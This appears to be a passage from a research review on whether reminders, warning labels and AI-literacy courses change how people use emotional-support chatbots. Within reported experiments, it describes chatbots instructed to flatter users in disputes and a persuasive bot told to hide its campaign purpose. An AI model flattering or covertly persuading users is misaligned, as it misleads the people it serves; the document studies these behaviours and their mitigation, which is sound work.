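Even if the change in intentions was real, behaviour may have changed less. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined the results of 47 randomised experiments in which the treatment significantly changed what people intended to do and researchers later compared what the groups did. On average, a change in intention of *d* = 0.66 led to a change in behaviour of *d* = 0.36, a little more than half as large.

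Applying this ratio to Ayre's animation gives:

expected change in behaviour = 0.70 × (0.36 / 0.66) ≈ 0.38

If half of people like those in the control group would ask ChatGPT a higher-risk health question in the next month, an effect of 0.38 would mean that about 35 in 100 of those who watched the animation would do so, instead of 50. That would be an excellent result for a film of less than four minutes.

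The estimate is probably too generous. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, point out that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments that did not significantly shift intentions. Intentions moved by only 0.07 in these experiments, but behaviour changed by 0.20. Some of the treatments must have worked in other ways, perhaps by making people feel more capable. A straight line through the two pairs of averages, though a crude method, suggests that a shift of 0.70 in intention accounts for a change in behaviour of only about 0.19. In that case, 42 in 100 people would still ask, rather than 35.

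Later reviews of particular behaviours give different ratios. According to Conner and Norman, Rhodes and Dickau combined 11 experiments on exercise, in which a change of 0.45 in intention came with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. McDermott and colleagues combined 25 experiments on exercise and diet, and found changes of 0.64 in intention and 0.41 in behaviour. Applied to the animation, these ratios would give a change in behaviour of about 0.23 and 0.45 respectively. Any estimate from 0.2 to 0.45 is therefore defensible for an average health behaviour.

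Nearly everything known about the gap between intentions and behaviour suggests that it would be wider for seeking comfort from a chatbot than for an average health behaviour. Webb and Sheeran found that changing intentions had less effect on behaviour where habit was likely to take over, as it does when people do something often and in the same setting. A student who talks to a chatbot in bed most nights fits that description. Intentions also mattered less when people had little control over the behaviour, and she has few alternatives at that hour. The effect of changing intentions was also smaller when researchers followed people for more than about eleven weeks, and dependence may take months to develop. Conner and Norman add that treatments meant to change attitudes have more effect when they encourage people to do something than when they ask them to do less of it. This partly favours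 Zhang's warning, which encouraged students to seek professional help as well as to rely less on the chatbot.

An average effect also does not show how the failures are distributed. *Predicting and Changing Health Behaviour* (2015) describes how Orbell and Sheeran sorted people into four groups, according to whether they intended to act and whether they did. In Sheeran's later review of a range of health behaviours, about half of the people who intended to act never did, while 93% of those who did not intend to act took no action. People who say they will see a counsellor are therefore much less believable than people who say they will not, and Zhang's experiment measured how many more students moved towards saying they would.

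*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews research on why people fail to do what they intend. They forget, miss the moment, or talk themselves into an exception. Emotions can also interfere. In one study, patients who worried about a coming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even though they strongly intended to go. In others, low mood and agitation led people to take risks they had not planned to take. People who set a goal while calm also tend to underestimate how they will feel later, which psychologists call the cold-to-hot empathy gap. All three chatbot experiments used a form to ask people what they would do. A student who sincerely agrees on such a form to contact the counselling service may not do so when she is distressed.

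Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, reviewed meta-analyses from many fields and found that programmes aimed at people's knowledge had negligible effects on their behaviour. Education about climate change, for instance, shifted relevant behaviour by a *d* of 0.09, and information about vaccines raised the odds of vaccination by only 4%. If the animation is a knowledge programme, its effect is likely to be nearer to 0.1 than to 0.4.

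This does not really contradict Webb and Sheeran. They estimated what happens after a treatment has changed intentions, while Albarracín and colleagues also included lessons that did not change them. The animation did change stated intentions, which many lessons fail to do. But the questions used to measure those intentions closely followed the animation's content, and an intention that fades within days is of little use. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour much better when they stay the same over time, but none of the three experiments measured intentions twice.

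Albarracín and colleagues found larger effects for programmes that teach people how to carry out a specific behaviour, give them social support, or make the behaviour easier to access. By that reasoning, shortening a six-week wait for counselling would do more than telling students that chatbots are not counsellors. In the earlier example, the counsellor and her client planned that the client would ring her sister after three bad nights. That plan is also closer to these methods than a warning is, because it settles in advance what to do and when. The chatbot experiments tested explanations and warnings, so they don't show whether adding such a plan would have helped.

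### Testing what people do

Measuring people's general trust in AI does not show whether they will rely on it in a particular case. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* treated trust in AI and reliance on a particular AI-written article as separate outcomes, since a person can trust AI in general and still reject what it says about one topic. The reverse seems just as likely with emotional support. A user may tell a researcher that chatbots are untrustworthy and still confide in one, because she cares more about being listened to than about whether the chatbot is reliable.

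Experiments can include a real conversation with a chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers warned some participants about AI and then had everyone talk to a language model that tried to change their minds. Participants had to exchange at least three messages with it before they stated their views again. This tested the warning against a fluent chatbot, as in real use, and the researchers measured whether people's opinions had changed instead of asking whether they expected them to. The same method would work for studying emotional support chatbots, although political opinions are very different from loneliness.

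Researchers could randomly assign students to a working emotional-support chatbot with or without a boundary warning, let them use it for a month, and record whether they opened a link to the counselling service or booked an appointment. Zhang and colleagues propose measures of this kind. The sample size needed depends on which estimate of the gap is right. If the effect on behaviour were 0.38, about 110 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it, and Ayre's trial already had more than that. If it were 0.2, each group would need nearly 400. The researchers would also have to plan for dropouts and have somebody ready to respond if a participant told the chatbot that she wanted to die.

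## Reminders that a chatbot is not human, and labels warning of flattery

New York's requirement that companion chatbots remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human took effect in November 2025 without a month-long trial of the kind just described. In February 2026, two researchers argued that such reminders may be useless or even harmful. In June, a large experiment found that a plain notice of this sort made no detectable difference to people asking a chatbot about a quarrel. The experiment addresses only part of the researchers' argument, and the rest is untested.

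### What legislators hoped reminders would do

One reason for reminders is that some people mistake chatbots for humans. A July 2025 California Legislature analysis of SB 243 warned that many bots are hard to identify as bots. It described a Belgian man who died by suicide after coming to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person. A notice would at least have informed him that Eliza was not human.

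New York assembly member Alex Bores gave a different reason for reminders. Users know that a companion is AI, he said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), but "start to treat it like it is a human". He thinks a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. An earlier California Legislature analysis likewise presented periodic notices as a way to counteract addiction and harm to users' relationships with other people.

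Early versions of SB 243 would have required a notice to every user every three hours. TechNet and other trade groups objected that this was unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots, which people are less likely to confuse with a human. The committee's analyst replied that the bill was about emotional entanglement and not just deception. This answers the objection to covering general-purpose chatbots, but if people grow attached to something they know is a machine, it isn't obvious why telling them so again should help. The final law kept the three-hour notice only for known minors, so for adults it relies only on the argument about deception.

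### The argument against reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, published their objections to these reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. It has several steps, and there is less evidence for the later ones.

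Laestadius and Campos-Castillo start from the claim that users already know a chatbot is not human. Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, reports that the two had earlier studied users of Replika, which its maker openly advertises as AI, and found people forming long friendships and romances with it while fully aware of what it was. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, likewise reports that the people Data & Society interviewed about emotional support were not confused about what chatbots are. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults whom they had just been chatting with. In every group, including the one that had seen no label, 98–99% answered that it was an AI chatbot.

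For most adults, then, the first step is well supported. But Laestadius also notes that someone can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". Higley (2026) notes in *Ask the expert* that New York's reminder must also state that the companion cannot feel human emotion. That statement may contradict something users half believe, so it might have more effect than the statement that the chatbot isn't human.

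Knowing that a chatbot is not human does not prevent attachment. Besides the Replika study, *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), which summarises Reddit posts, describes an isolated user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. When an update made the companion colder, the user grieved, despite recognising that it was not human. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), says that people respond socially to such systems in a way they don't really control. Karpas compares the systems to the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet of the 1990s that children and adults cared for while knowing it was a toy.

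This evidence shows that knowing a chatbot is not human is not enough to protect people. It does not refute Bores, who did not assume that users were unaware of this. A reminder might still work by bringing the fact back to mind, much as a ringing phone reminds someone absorbed in a film that they are watching actors. A little evidence supports this idea. Yin, Jia and Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI can help people feel heard, but that an AI label weakens the effect. It is unclear whether the effect stays weaker once the label is gone.

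Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders may cause distress. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is not a person. A companion user in a study by Nguyen and colleagues said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as if there was no one else. A notice at that moment could plausibly make things worse. Laestadius also found that Replika users were especially distressed when their companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion, and some described feeling suicidal. In those cases the companion itself had changed, whereas a standard notice beside the chat leaves its personality as it was, so the Replika evidence applies to such notices only by analogy. It would apply more closely to a reminder that the character delivers in its own voice, which is a reason for companies to avoid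 that method.

The most surprising claim is that reminders could strengthen users' bond with a chatbot. The reasoning is that people confide in a chatbot partly because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding makes people feel closer. Both steps have some support. In *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, users valued being able to check in many times a day without burdening friends or family. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review, notes that human-like features sometimes make people disclose less to counselling chatbots. Campos-Castillo relies on decades of research on intimate disclosure for the link to closeness, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that disclosure to AI companions can heighten dependence and attachment.

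However, nobody has shown that a reminder makes anyone confide more. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the argument's first step. If users already know that the chatbot is not human and a reminder adds nothing, it can't make them more open either. If being reminded does change how they behave, it could just as well weaken the attachment, as Bores hopes, as strengthen it. The two effects might occur in different people, but the argument gives no way of telling which would be more common.

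The gravest possible risk, raised by Campos-Castillo, is that reminding a vulnerable person that the companion cannot be reached "in this reality" could prompt them to try to leave this reality and join it. She points to one young person who expressed such a wish in a final message, and to two teenagers who had repeatedly written a phrase from an online community about "shifting" to other realities. She says it is unclear whether that community led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and poor mental health drove both. Neither example links a death to a reminder, so the risk is conjecture, but it is serious enough that someone should check it before reminders become universal.

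Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want chatbots to pass as human. Laestadius would prohibit ambiguous marketing and chatbots that lie about what they are. But she objects to repeatedly reminding people who knowingly sought out a chatbot that it is not human, and she disagrees with the American Psychological Association's advice to developers on this point. Both researchers want studies of how best to word reminders and when companies should pause them. They expect reminders to do the most harm when a lonely user is seeking support.

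Oduro agrees that users are not confused but recommends nearly the opposite timing, with regular disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges. These would cover the system's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence, so they could at least tell users something new. But they might feel like a rebuke to someone who is crying. Choosing between the two proposals would require an experiment that varied both the content and the timing of the notice.

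### An experiment on warning labels

The best test so far of a plain AI notice is a study of sycophancy, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of 2,610. Each participant had experienced a dispute like one of four the researchers described, such as a dispute over excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business.

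Participants discussed their own dispute with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. It was not to suggest an apology, or any other step, unless the user asked about one. Everyone therefore talked to a flatterer. Chance decided which banner stayed above the chat throughout:

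- The control group saw no banner.
- The basic disclosure was "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated the sycophancy label and added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table gives each label's effect compared with no banner, as Cohen's *d*. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

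| Outcome | Basic disclosure | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | under 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Its perceived objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Feeling understood and cared for | under 0.08 either way | at most 0.07 either way | at most 0.07 either way |
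| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The basic disclosure had no distinguishable effect on any measure. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, and the impact label also lowered their rating of its replies' quality (*d* = −0.14). These effects are small. With the largest, −0.18, about 57% of the people who saw the label would score below the control group's average.

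Ibrahim and colleagues also write that the labels reduced dependence on the AI. They base this on one question, which asked participants how likely they were to use the model again for similar problems. The question does not measure emotional dependence, and the researchers did not observe whether participants used the model again.

No label significantly changed how participants saw their own part in the dispute or what they meant to do about it, but this doesn't show that the labels are ineffective. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered, and that they would call a label ineffective only if its 95% interval ruled out an improvement that large. For belief in being right, the intervals for the two stronger labels include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. For the intention to repair, the interval for the sycophancy label includes improvements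 of up to 0.17. A modest benefit is therefore still possible in three of the six comparisons, and in a fourth, for the basic disclosure, the interval ends at the 0.15 threshold.

The gap between perception and influence is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. The impact label changed perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and belief in being right by a similar 0.09, which was not. The researchers compared each label with the control group but did not test whether the labels affected perception more than influence. If half of each change passes on to the next step, as in the hypothetical course described at the start, a fall of 0.16 in trust would change people's view of the quarrel by 0.08, which is about what happened. Detecting an effect that small would take some 2,450 people per group, and this experiment had about 650. The evidence for a real gap is better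 for the intention to repair, where the impact label had no visible effect and its interval rules out any improvement above 0.09.

On either reading, a warning that stayed on the screen for the whole conversation achieved little where it mattered.

### How influence can outlast trust

Suppose the twenty-year-old student complains about her flatmate to a chatbot with the sycophancy label above it. She reads the label, believes it, and rates the chatbot as less objective. But she still feels understood, still thinks her flatmate is selfish, and does not apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why this could happen.

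A label may change what a user thinks of the chatbot on reflection, while the flattery works through her feelings. Ratings of feeling understood, validated and cared for hardly changed under any label, and in earlier research cited by the paper, flattery still influenced people's behaviour when they recognised it as insincere. Both findings fit this explanation. Or she may accept that chatbots flatter people but not believe that they flatter her, much as some of Zhou's participants thought the risk cards were about other users. The researchers' third suggestion is that a label gives users a false sense of understanding the system, which can make them rely on it more.

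There may be a simpler reason too. The label gives the student grounds to ignore the chatbot's approval, but no grounds to think she was wrong. If she entered the conversation believing that she was in the right, discounting the chatbot entirely would only bring her back to where she began. What she lacks is her flatmate's side of the story, which no banner can supply. The experiment can't test this explanation, because participants judged their own conduct only after the conversation. It also had no group that talked to a less flattering chatbot, so it can't show how much influence there was for the labels to remove. (Other experiments, described later, make that comparison.)

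In other circumstances, a label can reduce a chatbot's influence if it discloses the chatbot's instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's preregistered experiment, participants chatted with a persuasive bot about one of 60 British policy issues, after learning that a campaign had sent it. Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the campaign's position on a 100-point scale without a label, and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The difference was small enough to meet the preregistered test of equivalence. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it correctly, so the result wasn't due to people overlooking it. Attitudes moved only 6.3 points in a third group, which also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

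That disclosure worked, but the sycophancy label did not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the disclosure worked because people learned something new from it. Participants who had read the instructions silently argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder. They also knew exactly which way the chatbot would push, whereas Ibrahim's participants read only that it "may" agree with them, although the researchers had ordered it to. A blunter label, such as "This chatbot has been told to take your side", might have done better. However, an honest company could seldom use one, because nobody has given that order in ordinary products. The topics also differed, and it is probably easier to resist political persuasion than a sympathetic listener who thinks you behaved well in a quarrel.

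### Reminders and break prompts over weeks

In both experiments, people had one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas the laws concern people who return to the same chatbot for months. No published experiment appears to have repeated reminders over days or weeks with users of companion chatbots, or to have tested whether prompts to take a break reduce use or dependence.

Trials of the right length exist, but they did not test reminders. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with its user in four-week trials with 3,534 people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. Either design could have included a group that received reminders.

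Break prompts are already in use without such tests. OpenAI announced one for long ChatGPT sessions, The Decoder reports. Interviewees in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of AI for people with cognitive impairments, described systems that limit continuous conversation or suggest doing something else. One said a doctor had recommended such a system because the patient liked chatting with AI and was "quite addicted to the internet". These accounts do not show whether anyone used the systems less.

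Timers may also track the wrong behaviour. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who felt dependent on AI differed from others in how often they used chatbots and in how their use had changed over time, but not significantly in how long their sessions lasted. The study relies on self-reports and covers dependence on AI in general. If the pattern holds for emotional support, a reminder triggered after three hours would miss many of the people it is meant for, and one based on the number of visits in a month would be more likely to reach them.

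Laestadius told Kokal that researchers have not filled the gap because the people who matter most are in emotional crisis, which is hard to imitate in a laboratory and which an ethics board would hesitate to approve. A trial would also need many participants. Suppose 1% of users express suicidal thoughts soon after a certain point in a conversation, and a reminder at that point raises the share to 1.5%. A trial would need about 7,750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Most university teams could not recruit that many, but a company with millions of users easily could. Laestadius would like companies to open their data to researchers and commit to publishing the results whatever they are.

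New York's law allows such a trial, since it sets three hours as the longest interval between reminders. A company could randomly assign users to a reminder every hour or every three hours, then compare how often they came back, how they said they felt, and how many needed a crisis referral. Testing California's notice to minors would be less informative because the notice combines the reminder with a prompt to take a break. If children who received it logged off sooner, researchers couldn't tell which message was responsible.

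### What the label study means for required notices

The label study gives legislators good reason to doubt that simply telling adults that a chatbot is not human will change how they take its advice. Its banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation, so participants had more opportunity to read it than they would a notice every three hours. But a constant banner is easy to stop noticing, and Bores's case depends on interrupting users, which the study did not do. The study also did not measure attachment, loneliness or distress, so it can't show whether reminders weaken a bond formed over months or hurt the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

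These experiments also don't weaken the case for honest disclosure. Someone who might mistake a bot for a person, as the Belgian man did, is entitled to the truth whether or not it changes his behaviour. California's rule for adults and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act both focus on situations where it isn't obvious that the user is talking to a bot. The case for using notices to protect people against dependence is weaker. Oduro complains that notices have become a core part of laws on companion chatbots, while few of those laws limit designs that make adults dependent.

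Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that companies should address flattery by changing the model, for instance by having it offer several perspectives or ask questions before it takes a side. New York's second law takes roughly this approach for minors by restricting flattery instead of labelling it.

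## Training courses and workshops evaluated

Warning labels did not change how people judged a quarrel, but a course might still work because it can teach more than the sentence or two that fits on a label. It can explain why chatbots flatter people, give learners practice and correct their mistakes. In several of the evaluations below, people trusted AI less after the teaching, but there is little evidence that they became less willing to confide in it. Most of these studies had no more than a few dozen participants and no control group, and none followed up with learners months later.

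### Two lessons about voice assistants

The most relevant lessons were about voice assistants such as Alexa. Markus, Baumann and colleagues wrote two online modules of about 25 minutes each at the University of Würzburg and tested them in April 2024. They describe the modules in *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (2025).

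The module on human-likeness begins with a 1944 film of moving geometric shapes, which viewers tend to see as characters. It then explains that people also apply social habits to computers, such as gender stereotypes and returning favours, and can therefore trust a human-like assistant too much and share too much personal information with it. The module does not teach people how to resist these tendencies.

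The module on tactics covers the design features that make an assistant seem human, the traits that make users susceptible (including loneliness) and several ways to resist persuasion. In one exercise, learners study cases and work out what the assistant is doing and why. For example, an assistant that praises users and asks them questions can prolong a conversation, so that they reveal more than they meant to. Companion chatbots do much the same, so a teacher could adapt this exercise for emotional support fairly easily.

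Thirty-six students took the module on human-likeness and 34 took the one on tactics. Their average age was about 21, most were women, and they received course credits. Nearly half of each group used voice assistants less than once a month or never, and three of the 70 used one daily. The students answered the same questions on scales from 1 to 5 immediately before and after the lesson. The table shows the average scores, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

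| Outcome | Human-likeness module | Tactics module |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how assistants persuade | 3.47 → 3.93* | 3.37 → 4.08* |
| Belief that one can recognise persuasion | 3.31 → 3.08 | 3.00 → 3.44* |
| Belief that one can avoid persuasion | 3.42 → 3.00* | 3.62 → 3.35 |
| Seeing assistants as intelligent and intentional | 3.64 → 3.47* | 3.74 → 3.71 |
| Seeing assistants as warm and friendly | 2.68 → 2.58 | 2.77 → 2.60 |
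| Trust in assistants with personal data | 2.29 → 1.96* | 2.35 → 1.92* |
| Willingness to disclose personal information | 2.38 → 2.19 | 2.43 → 2.40 |
| Sense of control over one's privacy | 2.23 → 2.23 | 2.04 → 2.42* |

All of these outcomes are self-reported. Even "recognition" is the students' opinion of their own ability to spot persuasive messages, since nobody tested them with one.

The clearest changes were in understanding and trust. Markus and colleagues report effects on trust of about half a standard deviation, but they divide by the spread of individual changes, which often makes effects look larger than the Cohen's *d* used so far. By the usual formula, trust fell by about 0.4 after the human-likeness module and 0.6 after the tactics module, and the change in how far people saw assistants as intelligent and intentional was about 0.2 rather than 0.36. Whether people see a chatbot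 as warm and friendly matters more for emotional support, and that hardly changed.

The module on human-likeness made students less confident that they could avoid being persuaded. Markus and colleagues suggest that students had an "aha" moment, realising how much an assistant could influence them without their noticing. That seems plausible, since the module described the danger but offered no defence. The module on tactics did offer defences, but students who took it felt better able to recognise persuasion and no better able to avoid it. The researchers think resisting persuasion takes practice with realistic situations, which a short lesson of reading and exercises can't provide.

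The study had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of this the lessons caused. As in Zhang's experiment, students answered the questions straight after reading a text that had made the sensible answers clear. Markus and colleagues argue sensibly that the modules did more than make students generally more critical, because each produced a different pattern of changes, but the patterns are less distinct than they look. Willingness to disclose fell by 0.19 after one module, reported as marginally significant, and by 0.03 after the other. Judging from the published test statistics, the difference between these two changes is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

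### When the words change but the trust does not

Another 2025 evaluation, an exploratory study by Wood, Nuñez Castellar and IJsselsteijn, found nearly the reverse. It examined how AI literacy training affects anthropomorphism and trust in conversational AI. According to the summary in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), training can change anthropomorphic language without matching changes in self-reported anthropomorphism or trust. The activity in the European school framework that has pupils replace "AI understands" with a more accurate phrase could have the same limited effect. A pupil might learn to say that a chatbot "generates a supportive reply" but still look forward to the reply as much as before.

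Courses may differ in their findings on trust partly because they measure different kinds of it. The Würzburg questions were about trusting an assistant with data, while other studies measure trust in its information. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, 270 American Reddit users rated an AI assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning whether it seemed to have their interests at heart. Among people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human-like also thought it more benevolent, but not reliably more able or honest. These are correlations from a single survey, but they suggest that a course on emotional use should measure perceived benevolence in particular, because a student can doubt a chatbot's facts and still feel that it is on her side.

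### More trust after ten days with ChatGPT

A course in South Korea had the opposite effect on trust from the Würzburg modules. Han, Lee and Ham (2025), in *Learner perception changes of ChatGPT over ten days*, questioned 23 beginners before and after a course in which they used ChatGPT to learn Python programming. Afterwards the learners saw ChatGPT as more human-like and trusted it more, but also worried more about privacy. All three increases were statistically significant. The learners said ChatGPT had made programming easier to start, and they wanted to continue.

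Comparing the Korean course with the Würzburg modules can't establish that reading about AI makes people wary while using it makes them trust it, because the two differed in almost every other respect too. The Korean course taught programming rather than the risks of chatbots, lasted much longer and involved a different technology. It also had no control group, so the learners' views might have changed anyway. The explanation is still plausible, since ten days of help from a patient and capable tutor would give most people some reason to trust it.

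Other courses show that practical work does not always increase trust. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and then choose between two acceptable replies to learn which earns a higher reward. Their score rises or falls after each choice. The tutorial also includes examples of manipulation and shows how models use emotional appeals.

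The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale among those who did the tutorial. In a study without a control group, that would have looked like a success for the tutorial. But trust also fell in the group that watched the video, from 4.91 to 4.54. The effect of the tutorial itself is the difference between the two changes:

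effect on trust = (4.70 − 5.13) − (4.54 − 4.91) = −0.43 + 0.37 = −0.06

This is close to zero and not statistically significant. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell in both groups because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. Answering the same question twice may also have contributed.

The tutorial did affect people's choices. Afterwards, all participants talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular reason or book a featured hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the tutorial group (95% interval 4% to 65%). In the control group, 32.4% of those asked for money for no reason agreed to pay. If the average effect applied to that request, the tutorial would have reduced this share to about 22%. These choices are closer to real behaviour than stated intentions are, but participants knew that no real money would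 change hands.

The result is encouraging for literacy teaching but does not fit the usual explanation, that knowledge changes behaviour by calibrating trust. The tutorial group rated their own AI literacy higher (*d* ≈ 0.6), yet people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, and neither were people with less trust in AI. Perhaps the tutorial taught people to notice sales tactics, which a general questionnaire about AI would not measure, or perhaps self-ratings are too poor a measure of knowledge to show the connection. The tutorial was also more interactive than the video, so its format may have mattered as well as its content. Fan and colleagues recommend a more closely matched control.

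Learning to resist a sales pitch may not help much with emotional support, where the chatbot's replies often contain no request. The tutorial also seems to have reduced persuasion for good causes as well as bad ones, so it could make a despairing user less likely to follow a chatbot's advice to ring a crisis line.

Hands-on use is therefore unlikely to fully explain the Korean result. The type of activity probably matters more, since solving programming problems with a chatbot shows people its strengths, while acting out its training shows them how it produces answers. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning learners to a lesson on risks, a week of practical use, both or neither.

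### Less trust, but no less disclosure

The workshop with thirteen young adults of colour, described earlier, combined practical use with teaching about risks. Before and after it, Jeon and colleagues surveyed the twelve people who attended both days.

| Measure | Scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots' information or advice | 1–5 | 3.33 | 2.92 |
| Conversations with chatbots compared with those with friends | 1–5 | 2.50 | 2.08 |
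| General attitude to AI | 1–5 | 3.23 | 3.59 |
| Disclosure of personal matters to chatbots | 1–7 | 3.79 | 4.06 |
| ChatGPT literacy, self-rated | 1–5 | 4.03 | 4.19 |

Participants' trust fell even though they had used ChatGPT themselves. They still expected to tell chatbots as much as before, if anything slightly more, and their general view of AI became more favourable.

The workshop had twelve participants and no control group, so these figures are useful only for deciding what to test next. The researchers measured trust with a single question, and the fall in the average from 3.33 to 2.92 is a total of five points, which five participants each moving down one step would produce. The researchers sensibly report only averages and spreads and do not claim statistical significance. The disclosure questions asked about current habits before the workshop and intended future use afterwards,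 so the small rise may reflect the change in wording.

The workshop may also have encouraged disclosure. Participants wanted ChatGPT to know more about their backgrounds, so someone could leave trusting its advice less but believing the advice would improve if she told ChatGPT about her family.

Students who took the Würzburg module on tactics showed a similar pattern. Their trust clearly fell, but their willingness to disclose barely fell. The two samples are small and the measures differ, but both results suggest that people who trust a chatbot less may not tell it less. A course that aims to protect privacy should therefore measure disclosure directly.

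### What an evaluation of a school lesson would need

No one appears to have published a trial of a school lesson on AI companions, or registered one with results pending. The lessons that charities and schools already offer are therefore based on their writers' judgment and on studies of adults learning about other subjects.

A useful trial would need a control group that receives a different lesson of the same length, perhaps on online shopping. Schools that don't want to withhold the lesson could give it to the control classes the following term. It is easier to randomly assign whole classes than individual pupils, who would tell one another what they had learned. But classmates share teachers and friends and so tend to resemble one another, which means that 25 pupils in one class provide less information than 25 strangers. The number of pupils has to increase by this factor:

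1 + (class size − 1) × share of the variation that lies between classes

If classes have 25 pupils and 5% of the variation in chatbot use lies between classes, the required sample is multiplied by 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. Detecting an effect on behaviour of *d* = 0.38 would then take about 240 pupils (roughly ten classes) in each group instead of 110. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 35 classes per group, which is too many for one school but feasible for an education ministry.

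*In AI We Trust?*, a student research project with 200 undergraduates, compared lessons that described AI in technical or human-like terms, and measured trust and anthropomorphism immediately afterwards and again two weeks later. A follow-up after two weeks may show whether pupils remember a lesson, but dependence can develop over months, so a trial of companion chatbots should probably follow pupils for at least a school term. It should also report how many dropped out of each group, because if the heaviest users stop answering, average use will appear to fall even if nobody has changed their habits.

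The last requirement is a record of what pupils do. A pupil who has just learned that late-night use is a warning sign may under-report it, but a log from her phone would show when and how often she opened a chatbot. The log should cover every chatbot on the phone, since she might switch between them. Markus and colleagues also suggest checking privacy settings and how much personal information people disclose. They describe an earlier experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot that had first revealed things about itself. Researchers could use such a chatbot to test whether pupils who had taken the lesson disclosed less than pupils who had not.

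Logs show how long someone used a chatbot but not why, so an hour of chemistry homework looks the same as an hour spent seeking comfort unless somebody reads the conversations. Reading them would be intrusive, especially with children, though researchers could ask pupils to donate a sample, as Nguyen and colleagues did with adults. Time is also a poor measure of success by itself. It would count the workshop participant who planned to use chatbots as much as before but reveal less as a failure, and a pupil who gave up her chatbot and then talked to nobody as a success.

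Researchers should therefore also ask whom pupils turned to when they were upset, and how they felt when they could not use the chatbot.

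## Surveys and user accounts: whether knowledge protects

Nobody has yet tracked what pupils do after a lesson on companion chatbots, but researchers can compare people who know different amounts about AI. If knowledge protects users, those who know more should use chatbots more safely. The findings so far seem to conflict. People who knew more were less open to using AI and better at finding the right answer when a chatbot misled them, but they were also more likely to side with a chatbot against experts.

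### Three results that seem to disagree

Chiara Longoni, who teaches marketing at Bocconi University, found with two co-authors that lower AI literacy predicts greater openness to AI. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), she explains that they wanted to measure what people know about AI, not what they think they know, so they wrote two multiple-choice quizzes, of 25 and 17 questions, on what AI is, how it works and its ethical safeguards. They compared the scores with people's willingness to use AI or hand it a task. They had expected knowledge to go with more use, and repeated the study when it did not. The result held among students, online survey panels and people in particular occupations, mostly in the United States. Longoni thinks people who don't know how a program can write a poem find it magical.

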